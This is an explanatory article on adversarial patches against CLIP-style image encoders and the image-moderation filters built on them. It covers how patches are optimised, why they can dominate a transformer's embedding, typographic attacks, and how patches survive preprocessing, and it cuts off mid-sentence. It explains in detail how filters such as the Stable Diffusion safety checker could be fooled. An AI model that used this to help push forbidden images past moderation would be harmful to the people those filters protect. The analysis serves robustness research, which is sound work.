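# Adversarial patches against CLIP-style image encoders and automated content moderation

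## How CLIP-style encoders work and how moderation filters use them

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image whose pixels have been optimised to make a machine-learning model misread the whole picture. CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021, is a model that measures how well an image and a piece of text match. CLIP and its descendants are now a standard part of other systems, including image search tools, chatbots that accept images, and several of the automated filters that decide which images people get to see. These systems use them to turn an image into a list of numbers. A patch that changes those numbers might get a forbidden image past a filter. Whether it does depends on how the filter gets from the numbers to a decision, which varies greatly between filters.

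### Training on pictures and their captions

CLIP has two networks, an image encoder that turns a picture into a vector, called its embedding, and a text encoder that does the same for a sentence. Both vectors have the same length (768 numbers in ViT-L/14, the version used in the best-known open filters), so a program can compare them directly. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) trained the two encoders together on 400 million images from the internet and the text that accompanied them, so nobody had to sort the images into categories by hand.

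The comparison uses cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator divides out their lengths, so only their directions affect the score. Vectors that point the same way score 1, perpendicular vectors score 0 and opposite vectors score −1.

Training works on batches. Take N images and their N texts. There are N × N ways to pair an image with a text, and only N of them are right. Training adjusts both encoders so that cosine similarity rises for the N true pairs and falls for the N² − N false ones, which is the pulling together and pushing apart that the word "contrastive" refers to. The batches were huge: with 32,768 pairs in each, a single step covers more than a billion combinations. If s_ij is the cosine similarity between image i and text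 j, the quantity that training reduces for image i is

loss_i = −log [ exp(s_ii / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / τ) ]

The fraction is the share of the total score that goes to the image's own caption. As that caption's score rises further above the others, the fraction approaches 1 and the loss approaches zero. The temperature τ controls how strongly a given difference in scores affects the fraction, and it is learned during training along with the model's other parameters. Radford and colleagues also computed the same loss for each text against all the images, then averaged the two losses.

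For moderation, it matters that the loss would not change if every similarity in the batch rose by the same amount. Training raises a true caption's similarity relative to the false ones, so a picture and its correct description can still have a fairly low cosine similarity.

### A classifier made of words

Once the two encoders share a space, anyone can build a classifier by writing down labels. To sort photographs into dogs, cats and cars, a user embeds the sentences "A photo of a dog", "A photo of a cat" and "A photo of a car", embeds each photograph, and picks the sentence with the highest cosine similarity to it. This is called zero-shot classification because the user supplies no training examples. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 object categories, CLIP chose the right label for 76.2% of images. It matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, an older network, without training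 on the 1.28 million labelled ImageNet pictures that ResNet-50 learned from.

The wording of the labels affects accuracy. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet by writing "A photo of a" before each label, and another 3.5 by averaging the embeddings of 80 phrasings.

The result is an ordinary linear classifier whose weights come from a text encoder. CLIP multiplies each cosine similarity by a scaling factor, 1/τ, before converting the scores to probabilities, and Radford and colleagues capped that factor at 100. At the cap, a lead of only 0.05 in cosine similarity makes the leading label about 150 (e⁵) times as probable as its rival. Turning an image's embedding by a few degrees in the right direction can therefore, in principle, replace one confident answer with another.

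CLIP is no longer the strongest encoder of its type. Its best-known successor, SigLIP, treats every combination of image and text as a separate yes-or-no problem instead of making captions compete, which, as *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains, removes training's dependence on batch size. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) added a captioning task and further losses that improve the encoding of local detail. Its large model reaches 82.5% on ImageNet without training on it, against 75.5% for CLIP's ViT-L/14. Another successor, AIMv2, learns by generating pieces of the image and its text instead of by matching pairs. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranks encoders inside vision-language models, with versions of SigLIP 2 in the first six places and CLIP's standard-resolution ViT-L/14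 no higher than 25th. A patch built on CLIP may therefore face a different encoder in a newer system.

### Four kinds of filter

A moderation filter is any automated system that labels an image as allowed or not allowed. The simplest design that uses CLIP is zero-shot classification with a list of forbidden labels. Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI released openly in 2022, came with a safety checker of this kind. The code was public but had no documentation, and Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out from it what the checker does. It runs each new image through the ViT-L/14 encoder and compares the embedding with 17 stored vectors, each of them the text embedding of a forbidden concept. With φ(x) for the embedding of image x, c_k for the vector of concept k and t_k for that concept's threshold, the rule is:

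block x if cos(φ(x), c_k) > t_k for at least one k

Three more vectors represent "special care" concepts, and a match with any of them slightly lowers the 17 thresholds. (Some papers count 20 concepts because they add the two lists.) The thresholds lie between 0.18 and 0.22. A cosine of 0.19 corresponds to an angle of 79 degrees, which is close to perpendicular. Thresholds this low make sense only because contrastive training never required matching image-text pairs to score high.

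Stable Diffusion's developers had published the 17 vectors but not the words behind them. Rando and colleagues recovered the words for 15 of them by embedding long word lists and looking for exact matches. All the concepts concerned nudity or sex. Images of violence and gore passed the filter without any attack because none of the vectors represented them.

Other filters compare an image's embedding with something other than the embedding of a written description. Q16, a widely used research classifier, has two vectors that its developers tuned on labelled photographs, one for morally positive images and one for negative, and it assigns each image to the nearer vector. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) treats detecting explicit images as a search problem, in which the system compares a new image's embedding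 with those of other images, without using text.

Another approach is to train a small classifier on top of the embeddings. LAION did this to tag explicit pictures in LAION-5B, its collection of 5.85 billion image-text pairs. *LAION-5B* (2022) describes the classifier as a simple neural network on top of CLIP's ViT-L/14. According to Schuhmann's *CLIP based NSFW Detector* (2022), it takes an embedding and returns a score between 0 (safe) and 1 (explicit). Whoever runs it picks the cut-off. The tests in *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* (2025), for instance, count anything above 0.7 as unsafe. The classifier never receives the pixels, so it cannot correct the error if the encoder misrepresents the picture.

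These filters make mistakes even when nobody is attacking them. *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023) cites LAION's reported accuracy of 0.961 for its detector on 3,000 hand-labelled images. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested classifiers on about 10,000 real and AI-generated images, labelled in eleven categories of unsafe content. It scored them by F1, a measure between 0 and 1 that penalises both missed images and false alarms. On sexual images, the LAION detector scored 0.738 and the Stable Diffusion checker 0.785. The two papers' figures don't contradict each other, because they come from different measures and different images, but LAION's 0.961 shouldn't be assumed to hold for other sets of images.

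NVIDIA still offers the detector as a component of NeMo Curator, its data-cleaning software. The documentation's *NSFW Classifier* page has instructions for running the detector on embeddings from OpenAI's ViT-L/14. Filters can evidently stay in use for years after their encoders stop being state of the art.

Vision-language models are a third kind of moderator. They take an image and text and answer in text, so an operator can give one the rules in plain language and ask whether a picture breaks them. Many contain a CLIP-style encoder, and the open model LLaVA uses CLIP itself. Qu and colleagues tested LLaVA, InstructBLIP (also open) and OpenAI's GPT-4V on every image, using three differently worded prompts and taking a majority vote. GPT-4V had the highest overall F1, at 0.709. Its score for a single prompt ranged from 0.61 to 0.71 depending on the wording, and processing 1,000 images cost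 about $20 and took about 50 minutes. Those are 2024 figures for a model that OpenAI has since replaced, but they show why a site with heavy traffic might prefer a small classifier.

A vision-language model can also be one stage among several. *VMODA* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which software first enlarges and sharpens the image, picks out regions of interest, zooms in on them and extracts any written text. A vision-language model then checks all of this against the rules, and a language model reviews its answers. If the image passes, the vision-language model describes its objects, scene and implied meaning, and the language model then decides. Bao and colleagues added the zoom because vision-language models tended to caption the scene as a whole and overlook small offending details.

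*Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026) describes three commercial moderation services that customers send images to over the internet. OpenAI's omni-moderation returns a yes-or-no flag and scores for categories such as sexual content, violence and self-harm. Amazon Rekognition returns labels from a three-level hierarchy, with a confidence score for each. Google Cloud SafeSearch rates an image from very unlikely to very likely on five categories, including "adult", "violence" and "racy". Only OpenAI discloses the underlying model. It says omni-moderation is built on GPT-4o, its multimodal model from 2024, but this doesn't identify the image encoder. Amazon and Google disclose too little for outsiders to tell what kind of model they use, so any claim that a CLIP attack works on commercial moderation because all the services use CLIP is a guess.

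### Patches, perturbations and plain edits

Tom Brown and colleagues introduced the adversarial patch in 2017, four years before CLIP, so their targets were conventional image classifiers. The idea carries over directly. Let x be the original image, δ the optimised pixels and M a mask that is 1 inside the patch and 0 everywhere else. In the notation of Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Unfiltered and Unseen*, the altered image is

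x_adv = M ⊙ δ + (1 − M) ⊙ x

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Inside the mask the patch replaces the picture completely and its pixels may take any colour. Outside the mask nothing changes. A universal patch is one δ that somebody has optimised to work on many different images, so an attacker can compute it once and paste it repeatedly.

A full-image perturbation makes the opposite trade. It may touch every pixel but may move none of them far:

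x_adv = x + δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change and ε is the limit. In Qu and colleagues' version, the attacker looks for the δ within that limit that most increases the model's error. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, the input size of the standard ViT-L/14, a patch covering 5% of the image can set about 2,500 pixels to any value. A full-image perturbation changes all 50,176 pixels slightly, and a person may not notice. A result for one attack is weak evidence about the other, because a defence that smooths away faint noise may leave a bold square intact, and a patch, unlike a full-image perturbation, must be placed where it doesn't cover the content.

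Blurring, greyscale conversion and colour inversion belong to neither group because these simple edits are not optimised against any model. Alecci and colleagues used only such edits in their audit of commercial services, so their findings are not direct evidence about patches.

### What the attacker knows and what counts as success

Optimising a patch usually requires gradients, which measure how a small change in each pixel would affect the model's output. Computing them requires access to the model's internals. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole target model. This is possible with the Stable Diffusion checker because its encoder, concept vectors and thresholds are all public. The words that the vectors represent were hidden, but the gradient calculation doesn't need them. In a grey-box attack, the attacker knows only part of the target, for example that a private classifier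 takes public CLIP embeddings as input. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and see the results, as any customer of a commercial service can. Qu and colleagues built perturbations against LLaVA and InstructBLIP but not GPT-4V, because OpenAI does not give access to that model's gradients.

Attackers usually get around the boundary by building the attack on a public model, called a surrogate, before trying it on the real target. An attack transfers if it also works on a model other than the one it was built on. Transfer has to be tested in each case, and Alecci and colleagues cite earlier work in which it dropped sharply when the surrogate and target differed in architecture or training data.

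For moderation, the attack success rate is the share of flagged images that the filter passes as safe after the alteration:

attack success rate = (images flagged before and passed after) / (images flagged before)

Suppose a filter receives 1,000 forbidden images and flags 800. An attacker alters those 800, and 80 now get through, so the attack success rate is 10%. This rate excludes the 200 images that the filter missed from the start, which also reach the public, so a filter can have a low attack success rate and still let many forbidden images through.

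Published figures need checking against the formula, because papers define its terms differently. Alecci and colleagues start from each service's own decision on the unaltered image. Amazon and Google don't return a plain yes or no, so the researchers counted an image as unsafe if Amazon returned any label or Google rated it "likely" or higher. A customer who set a different threshold would get a different rate. Qu and colleagues start from images that a classifier had judged correctly and count changes in both directions, so making it flag a harmless picture counts as much as making it accept a violent one. This is a fair test of robustness, but it doesn't measure how often forbidden images get through. Studies of a bare encoder may involve no moderation decision at all, and "success" can mean that CLIP picked the wrong label from a list or just that the embedding moved.

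### Why fooling an encoder is not the same as passing a filter

A patch can change an image's embedding substantially without changing a moderation filter's decision. For example, an image might score 0.24 against one of the Stable Diffusion checker's concepts and 0.23 against another, with both thresholds at 0.19. If a patch moves the embedding far enough to lower these scores to 0.10 and 0.20, the checker still blocks the image, because one score above its threshold is enough. Getting all 17 scores below their thresholds at once is a different problem from changing CLIP's label from "dog" to "toaster". A trained classifier such as LAION's has yet another decision boundary.

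A patch may also fail if the filter resizes or crops the image before encoding it, because this changes the pixels the patch was optimised for. Zooming is a particular obstacle in a system like Bao and colleagues', which cuts out a region of the image and enlarges it. A patch in the corner can influence the embedding of the whole picture, but it contributes no pixels to an enlarged region that doesn't include it.

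Operators can also run several filters and block an image if any one of them flags it. Researchers commonly pair Q16 with NudeNet, a nudity detector that doesn't use CLIP. If a patch got past each of two filters half the time, and their failures were independent, it would get past both a quarter of the time. But two filters built on the same CLIP encoder share their input, so a patch that gets past one is likely to get past the other, and the second filter adds much less protection than this calculation suggests. Human moderators don't rely on the encoder, and a conspicuous square of noise on a photograph may draw their attention.

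Encoder results are still relevant to moderation, but how relevant depends on how much else the filter contains. The Stable Diffusion checker is an encoder followed by a few comparisons, all of them public, so an attacker who controls the embedding can target those comparisons directly. Outsiders don't know whether Amazon's or Google's service uses a CLIP-style encoder at all.

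## Why a small optimised region can change the embedding of a whole image

A patch that covers 5% of an image can change the encoder's output substantially, even though the other 95% stays the same. The encoder merges all parts of the image into one vector without limiting a region's influence to its share of the area, and an attacker can use the encoder's gradients to calculate the patch's pixels.

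### What the attacker optimises

With p for the patch's pixels and m for the mask, the patch equation from the previous section becomes

x' = (1 − m) · x + m · p

where the dot multiplies pixel by pixel. The attacker chooses a score J that depends on the embedding φ(x') and searches for the p that makes J as large as possible. One option is to raise the similarity to a chosen target embedding t, such as the text embedding of "A photo of a toaster":

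J(p) = cos(φ(x'), t)

The other is to lower the similarity to c, the embedding of what the image really shows:

J(p) = −cos(φ(x'), c)

*Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) attacks CLIP by putting a square patch at a random place in the image and minimising the cosine similarity between the image and the prompt that names its true class.

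The attacker's objective depends on the target. Against a zero-shot classifier, the attacker only needs to raise the score for "toaster" above the score for "dog". The Stable Diffusion checker uses thresholds, so the attacker has to lower the image's similarity to forbidden concepts. This may require only a modest change in the embedding's direction. If its cosine similarity to a concept is 0.25, turning it 14.5 degrees directly away from that concept would bring the similarity to zero.

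### One step of gradient ascent

Training an encoder means adjusting its weights to suit a fixed set of images. In a patch attack the weights stay frozen and only p changes. At each step, the attacker runs the patched image through the encoder and computes J. A backward pass through the network then gives the gradient ∇_p J, which has one entry for every colour value in the patch. Each entry measures how fast J would rise if that value rose. The attacker moves all the values a little way in the direction that increases J:

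p_new = p + η · ∇_p J(p)

The step size η is a small positive number. After each step, the attacker resets any colour value outside the valid range to the nearest valid value, then repeats the calculation with the new patch.

For the raising objective, it helps to look at the gradient where the backward pass begins, at the embedding. With z for φ(x'), it is

∇_z cos(z, t) = (1/‖z‖) · [ t/‖t‖ − cos(z, t) · z/‖z‖ ]

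The term in brackets is the target's direction minus its component along z. This difference is perpendicular to z, so the objective turns the embedding towards the target and does not improve when the embedding only gets longer. The backward pass converts this turn into changes to individual pixels, and the mask discards every change outside the patch.

A patch covering 5% of the image has about 2,500 pixels with three colour values each, which gives the attacker about 7,500 numbers to adjust, compared with the 768 in a ViT-L/14 embedding. This leaves the attacker many options, though it doesn't guarantee that a patch can produce every embedding. Optimising the patch requires the encoder's weights but nothing from the later stages of a filter, so a grey-box attacker who knows the encoder can do it.

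In *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime*, Fort (2021) used gradient steps to perturb entire images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested them on the CLIP encoder alone. CLIP typically gave the wrong target class a probability above 90% in fewer than 100 steps. Fort then replaced the labels with related ones that had not been used in the optimisation. An airplane altered to score as "frog" also scored as "toad", and another altered to score as "deer" matched "animal that lives in the forest and has antlers", though the effect was weaker with such indirect descriptions. These examples suggest that the optimisation had moved the embedding close to the target concept, and hadn't just exploited a quirk of one label's vector.

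### One patch for many images

A patch optimised on a single photograph can depend on the details of that photograph. To make a universal patch, the attacker maximises an average over many images. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, set out the standard form:

maximise over p: E_{x, l, r} [ log Pr(target class | A(p, x, l, r)) ]

A rotates or rescales the patch by r and pastes it onto image x at location l, and E is the average over random choices of x, l and r. Against CLIP, cosine similarity to the target embedding can replace the log-probability. Each step averages the gradients from a sample of images, so pixel changes that help on one image and hurt on the next cancel out, while changes that help on most of them accumulate.

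Brown and colleagues optimised such patches against five conventional image classifiers and measured success at each patch size on 400 test images. As a control, they pasted in a photograph of a real toaster, which fooled the classifiers much less often than a patch of the same size optimised for "toaster". They also printed a patch as a sticker and placed it beside a banana on a table. VGG16, one of the classifiers, labelled a photograph of the scene "banana" with 97% confidence before the sticker was added and "toaster" with 99% confidence afterwards.

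"Adversarial Patch" (Brown et al., 2017) argues that a classifier must learn to find the most salient object in a photograph, because the photograph may contain several objects but has only one correct label in the training data. The patch works by being more salient than real objects. This explanation fits CLIP less well, because CLIP learned from captions, which can mention several things.

Universality has a price. Brown and colleagues note that their patches had to be much larger than an alteration made for one image at one location. (Size and position are the subject of the next section.)

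### How a vision transformer combines the parts of an image

CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder is a vision transformer. It cuts a 224 by 224 pixel image into 256 squares, each 14 pixels wide, and turns each square into a vector called a token. Researchers often call these squares "patches", but here "patch" always means the adversarial kind. The encoder also adds a class token, a vector that doesn't correspond to any part of the image. A stack of layers then mixes the tokens repeatedly, and the final state of the class token becomes the image's embedding.

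The mixing works through attention. In each layer the network computes three vectors from every token: a query q, a key k and a value v. The weight that token i gives to token j is

w_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_n exp(q_i · k_n / √d)

where d is the length of the queries and keys. Token i's update is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. Every layer performs this calculation several times in parallel, in units called attention heads.

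Attention gives the class token a weighted average of information from the rest of the image. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TraceCLIP*, split that average into one term per image token and compared the terms with text embeddings. In ViT-L/14's last layer, the terms from inside an object's bounding box identified the object correctly 47.1% of the time, compared with 8.7% for the same tokens' own final states. The test used ordinary photographs with no attack, but the results support the idea that each small region contributes its own meaning to the embedding, and that an attacker who controls a region controls its contribution.

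The exponential in softmax also makes the attention weights sensitive to a change in a single score. If 256 image tokens all have the same score, each receives 0.4% of the weight. Raising one token's score by 4 increases its share to 18%, and raising it by 6 increases its share to 61%.

Some versions of CLIP are built on ResNet, a convolutional network, and have no class token. Their last step is also an attention-weighted sum over positions in the image, and *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) gives the formula.

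### A worked example

Suppose that the encoder has only one pooling step and that the image has only two ingredients. Let s be a vector of length 1 for the scene and p a vector of length 1 for the patch, perpendicular to s. (In this example p is a direction in the embedding space, not a set of pixels.) If a is the attention weight that the patch receives and k is the strength of its contribution, the pooled vector is

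z = (1 − a) · s + a · k · p

Because s and p are perpendicular, its similarity to the original scene is

cos(z, s) = (1 − a) / √[ (1 − a)² + (a·k)² ]

| Attention weight a | Strength k | Similarity to the scene | Turn away from the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.999 | 3° |
| 0.05 | 5 | 0.967 | 15° |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.919 | 23° |
| 0.30 | 5 | 0.423 | 65° |

The top row roughly represents an ordinary object that covers 5% of the image and receives 5% of the attention. Making the patch five times as strong, or giving it six times the attention, still leaves the embedding close to the scene. The patch dominates only when both changes are combined, as in the bottom row, where z has a similarity of 0.906 to the patch's direction, more than twice its similarity to the scene.

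The same arithmetic applies to a filter's threshold. For example, an image might score 0.24 against a forbidden concept when the threshold is 0.19. Adding a patch with a = 0.05 and k = 5 turns the embedding by 15 degrees, but the change in score depends on the direction of the turn. If the patch's direction is perpendicular to the concept, the score drops only to 0.232 and the filter still blocks the image. If the patch's direction has a cosine of −0.2 to the concept, the score drops to 0.181, which is below the threshold.

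The example is much simpler than a real encoder, which has many layers with many heads, each with its own weights. In a real encoder, the scene's tokens also attend to the patch, so the patch changes s as well as adding to it. Normalisation limits how large k can get, and a and k aren't independent, since both depend on the same pixels. The scene and patch vectors also needn't be perpendicular. The example shows that a small region could dominate the embedding, but experiments are needed to find out how often it does and by what mechanism.

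### Can a patch capture attention?

One proposed explanation is that a is large, meaning that the patch receives far more attention than its area would suggest. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) explains how one token could draw attention from all the others at once. If a layer's queries lie close together in one cluster and its keys in another, a patch whose key moves into the cluster of queries scores highly with nearly every token. Training seems to make this easier. The size of an attention score depends partly on how far the layer's query and key matrices can stretch a vector. In the first layer of ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, the largest stretch was about 61 after training, compared with 0.8 for random weights.

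Ordinary gradient ascent makes little use of the attention weights. A change to the patch can act through its value or through these weights, but Lovisotto and colleagues found that the attention part of the gradient was typically about 20 times smaller, because weights already near 0 or 1 barely respond to small changes in the scores. They therefore added a term to J that rewards a high score between the patch's key and the other tokens' queries, computed before the exponential flattens the gradient. One version uses only the class token's query.

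The test used 1,000 photographs, each with a patch in the top left corner that covered exactly one token, or 0.5% of the image. The targets were standalone image classifiers trained on ImageNet, not CLIP. The table gives the share of images that each model still classified correctly when the attack used the class-token version of the attention term.

| Model | No patch | Ordinary patch | Patch with attention term |
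|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 85.0% | 13.5% | 2.6% |
| DeiT-B (transformer) | 82.0% | 36.0% | 33.7% |
| ViT-T (small transformer) | 73.5% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| ResNet-50 (no attention layers) | 80.6% | 55.1% | not applicable |

The attention term clearly helped against ViT-B but did little against DeiT-B. In all three transformers, the ordinary patch did most of the damage without this term. If Lovisotto and colleagues are right about the gradients, that damage came mainly through the values, which corresponds to a large k in the worked example.

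The best evidence for attention capture comes from their test on DETR, an object detector. One version, built on ResNet-101, scored 54.4 out of 100 for finding and labelling objects in unaltered images. An ordinary patch covering less than 0.64% of the image cut the score to 31.8. A patch optimised only to attract attention in the first transformer layer cut it to 2.05. Misdirected attention can therefore be enough to break a model, but it isn't always. On the ResNet-50 version, the attention-only patch worked slightly better than the ordinary one at the largest patch size and no better at smaller sizes.

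In *Patch-Fool*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) also rewarded a patch for attracting attention. With one of 196 tokens altered, DeiT-B's accuracy on 2,500 images was 22.12% without the attention term and 18.95% with it. This small gain may understate the role of attention, because this version of the term uses the attention weights after the exponential, where the gradients are weak. Adding the term to the main objective without adjusting for conflicts between the two made the attack much weaker, leaving accuracy at 63.46%.

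Fu and colleagues compared a transformer, DeiT-S, with a convolutional network, ResNet-50, by altering a single token-sized square in each image. When they allowed only faint changes, DeiT-S kept 66.83% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 51.16%. When the pixels in the square could take any value, DeiT-S fell to 6.25% and ResNet-50 to 24.00%. The transformer was more robust to faint changes but more vulnerable to a strong, concentrated change, which is what an adversarial patch is. ResNet-50 has no attention layers, yet it also misclassified most images when the pixel values were unrestricted. Attention capture makes some transformers more vulnerable to patches, but it can't be the whole reason that patches work.

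Attention may matter less for moderation tasks. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) compares full-image perturbations that target the attention of CLIP and a similar encoder, DINOv2, with perturbations that target their embeddings. Targeting attention worked better for some tasks, but targeting the embedding worked better for those that depended on the overall representation of the image. Zero-shot filters and classifiers built on embeddings depend on this representation.

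### Words in the picture

CLIP responds to writing in images, a weakness that most earlier classifiers lacked. Goh and colleagues found units in CLIP's image encoder, which they call multimodal neurons, that respond to a concept in several forms. According to OpenAI, where the work was done, one neuron responds to a photograph of a spider, the written word "spider" and the character Spider-Man. Another responds to piggy banks and the string "$$$".

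If a word and an object activate the same neuron, a written label might pass for the object. Goh and colleagues tested this by overlaying a short text eight times on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They attacked only a ResNet CLIP encoder with a simple classifier trained on its output. The word "trash" changed the classification of 95.4% of the images to "waste container", "shark" changed 62.2% to "great white shark", and dollar signs changed 36.4% to "piggy bank". The text altered 7 to 8% of the pixels. Their best attack had a 97% success rate, which they describe as competitive with Brown and colleagues' patches, though those were tested on a different model.

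A written label counts as a simple edit here because nobody optimised its pixels. The researchers did select the words, though, by inspecting neurons and searching the list of class names for words that worked well, so other words may do worse. *Reading Isn't Believing* (Noever and Noever, 2021) reports individual examples, not a success rate, and the effect varied between them. The word "bee" on a Granny Smith apple produced the answer "bee", but a small "bike" on a picture of a Model T Ford lowered CLIP's confidence without changing its answer. A label on a crossword puzzle full of other letters had to be large to have any effect.

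More recently, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) traced how written words pass through the encoder. In *Dyslexify*, they overlaid wrong class names on photographs and checked, layer by layer, whether they could recover the written word from the class token. In transformer versions of CLIP of several sizes, information about the pictured object built up gradually, while information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network, just after a few attention heads that concentrate on text. To test whether these heads cause the errors, the researchers varied how the heads split the class token's attention between the token itself and the image. The more attention stayed on the class token, the less the written word affected the answer. In one example, the probability of the true label rose from 3.2% to 75.4%.

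In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result but found the heads differently. They separated heads that mostly encode written text from heads that mostly encode objects, then shifted the text heads' attention from the image to the class token. Across five versions of CLIP, this improved accuracy under written-label attacks by up to 46.9% and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by at most about 1%.

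These two experiments are the clearest causal evidence that a small region can control CLIP's embedding through attention. At least for writing, they also connect the attention explanation to the multimodal neuron one, by showing that particular heads carry a word's meaning from its place in the image into the class token. However, the experiments used legible words, and an optimised patch may change the embedding through a different mechanism. Brown and colleagues' patches worked on classifiers that had never learned to associate written words with objects, so multimodal neurons can't be necessary for a patch attack.

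Fort returned to CLIP in March 2021, just after Goh and colleagues' article, to test whether pixel changes or written words affect it more. In *Pixels still beat text*, Fort pasted handwritten class names onto CIFAR-10 images. The correct name raised CLIP's accuracy from 87.37% to 100% on all 10,000 test images, and a wrong name usually made CLIP choose the class it spelled. Adding a full-image perturbation too faint to notice could then override the written label, even a correct one, and make CLIP choose a class that matched neither the object nor the word. CLIP is therefore vulnerable to pixel changes that contain no text, as well as to written words.

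Fort also restricted where the changes could go. With the same limit on their strength, changes outside the label worked almost as well as changes everywhere. In one case, the target's probability was 96% instead of 98%. Changes confined to the label often failed to reach the target class. When Fort moved one altered label to new photographs, CLIP went back to naming the object in the picture. This is the closest Fort's experiments come to a patch, but the changes had to stay faint and were optimised for one image, whereas a universal patch can use any colours and is optimised over many images. In the terms of the worked example, both the area and the strength were small. The result is a reason to doubt that small, faint changes optimised for one image will carry over to other pictures, but it doesn't show what a bold universal patch would do.

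### The gap between images and texts

The remaining explanation concerns the embedding space itself. Image embeddings and text embeddings occupy separate regions of it, a separation that researchers call the modality gap. As a result, even a picture and a caption that fit each other well have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, reasoned that real photographs might be unable to get much closer to their captions, while artificial images could. They searched for single images that would match many captions at once by maximising the worst match in a set:

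maximise over x: min_k cos(φ(x), c_k)

where c_k is the embedding of caption k. This objective leaves no credit for an excellent match with a few captions and a poor one with the rest.

CLIP gave ten famous paintings similarity scores between 0.27 and 0.33 with their own titles. One optimised image, which looks like nothing in particular, scored 0.54 or 0.55 with all ten titles, so a search for "Mona Lisa" or "Guernica" would rank it above the real painting. Another image, optimised for 25 ImageNet classes, scored higher than 99.92% of the genuine photographs of those classes. Newer encoders, including a version of SigLIP, were vulnerable too.

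To test whether the gap was responsible, Freiberger and colleagues moved the two groups of embeddings partway towards each other. The share of genuine photographs that the existing image outscored fell from 99.92% to 3.2%, but that image had been optimised for the unshifted model. A new image optimised against the shifted model still outscored 63.2% of the photographs. The gap therefore accounts for part of the vulnerability, but much of the vulnerability remains after the gap narrows.

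The CLIPMasterPrints attacks were tested on encoders alone, and they altered the whole image. The most successful version generated every pixel from scratch, and another applied a fairly strong perturbation across a whole photograph. Freiberger and colleagues found that the misleading information was spread throughout the image, so cropping or covering part of it weakened the attack. A patch has to concentrate its effect in one place, so these results don't establish what a patch can do.

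Because of the gap between CLIP's image and text embeddings, ordinary images rarely have similarities above 0.3 with text, but an artificial image can. This explains how one picture could top the results of many different searches. The explanation applies to attacks that raise similarity, whereas an image that has to pass the Stable Diffusion checker needs lower similarities.

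## How patches are placed in images: size, position and survival

An attacker can add a patch to an image digitally, by overwriting some of the file's pixels, or physically, by printing the patch or making it from another material and placing it in view of the camera. Someone who uploads an image to a website controls the file, so digital insertion is the obvious way to get past a moderation filter. Physical placement matters when the attacker controls the scene but not the file, as with a surveillance camera.

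Whether a patch is digital or physical, the encoder rarely receives exactly the pixels the attacker chose. A digital patch has to survive processing by the website and the filter, usually resizing, cropping and compression. A physical patch goes through the same processing after the printer, camera, lighting, distance and viewing angle have already changed how it looks.

### Resizing, cropping and compression

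ViT-L/14 accepts images of 224 by 224 pixels. CLIP's usual preprocessing shrinks a larger photograph until its shorter side is 224 pixels, then keeps the central square. For a photograph of 1,600 by 1,200 pixels, the shrinking blends about 29 original pixels into each new one, so any finer detail in a patch disappears. The crop removes a strip 200 original pixels wide from both the left and the right, so a patch 150 pixels wide in the corner would never reach the encoder.

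A small shift can ruin a patch, because a vision transformer cuts the image into tokens along a fixed grid. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) optimised a new token-sized patch for each image, attacking standalone image classifiers rather than CLIP. On DeiT-tiny, a small transformer, these patches caused errors on 63.3% of the images that the model had classified correctly. Moving the finished patches by one pixel cut the rate to 2–3%. Moving them sideways or down by exactly one token, so that they lined up with the grid again, raised it to 28–29%.

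This sensitivity is much weaker if the attacker optimises the patch for a position off the grid. On the larger DeiT-small, Gu and colleagues measured a rate of 61.5% with aligned patches and 47.9% with patches optimised at random positions. *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (2022) describes a similar test, with the misaligned patches centred where four tokens meet. The aligned patches increased DeiT-small's loss much more, but both kinds reduced its accuracy under attack to 0%. A larger patch, which covers many tokens, may also be less sensitive to alignment than these single-token ones.

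Compression seems to do less damage. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) found that JPEG often undid small full-image perturbations but not larger ones, and patches change pixels by about as much as possible. In *Using Frequency Attention to Make Adversarial Patch Powerful Against Person Detector* (2022), saving patches as JPEGs and reloading them lowered their success by 2 to 12 percentage points. *Area is all you need* (2023) tested a repeating pattern against another object detector. The heaviest JPEG compression weakened the attack by 9 points, and resizing the image weakened it much more. All three studies tested classifiers or detectors, so their results don't give a survival rate for a patch on CLIP, especially after a particular website has processed the image.

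### Expectation over transformation

The standard way to make a patch durable is to include the expected damage in the optimisation. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, named this method expectation over transformation. They solve

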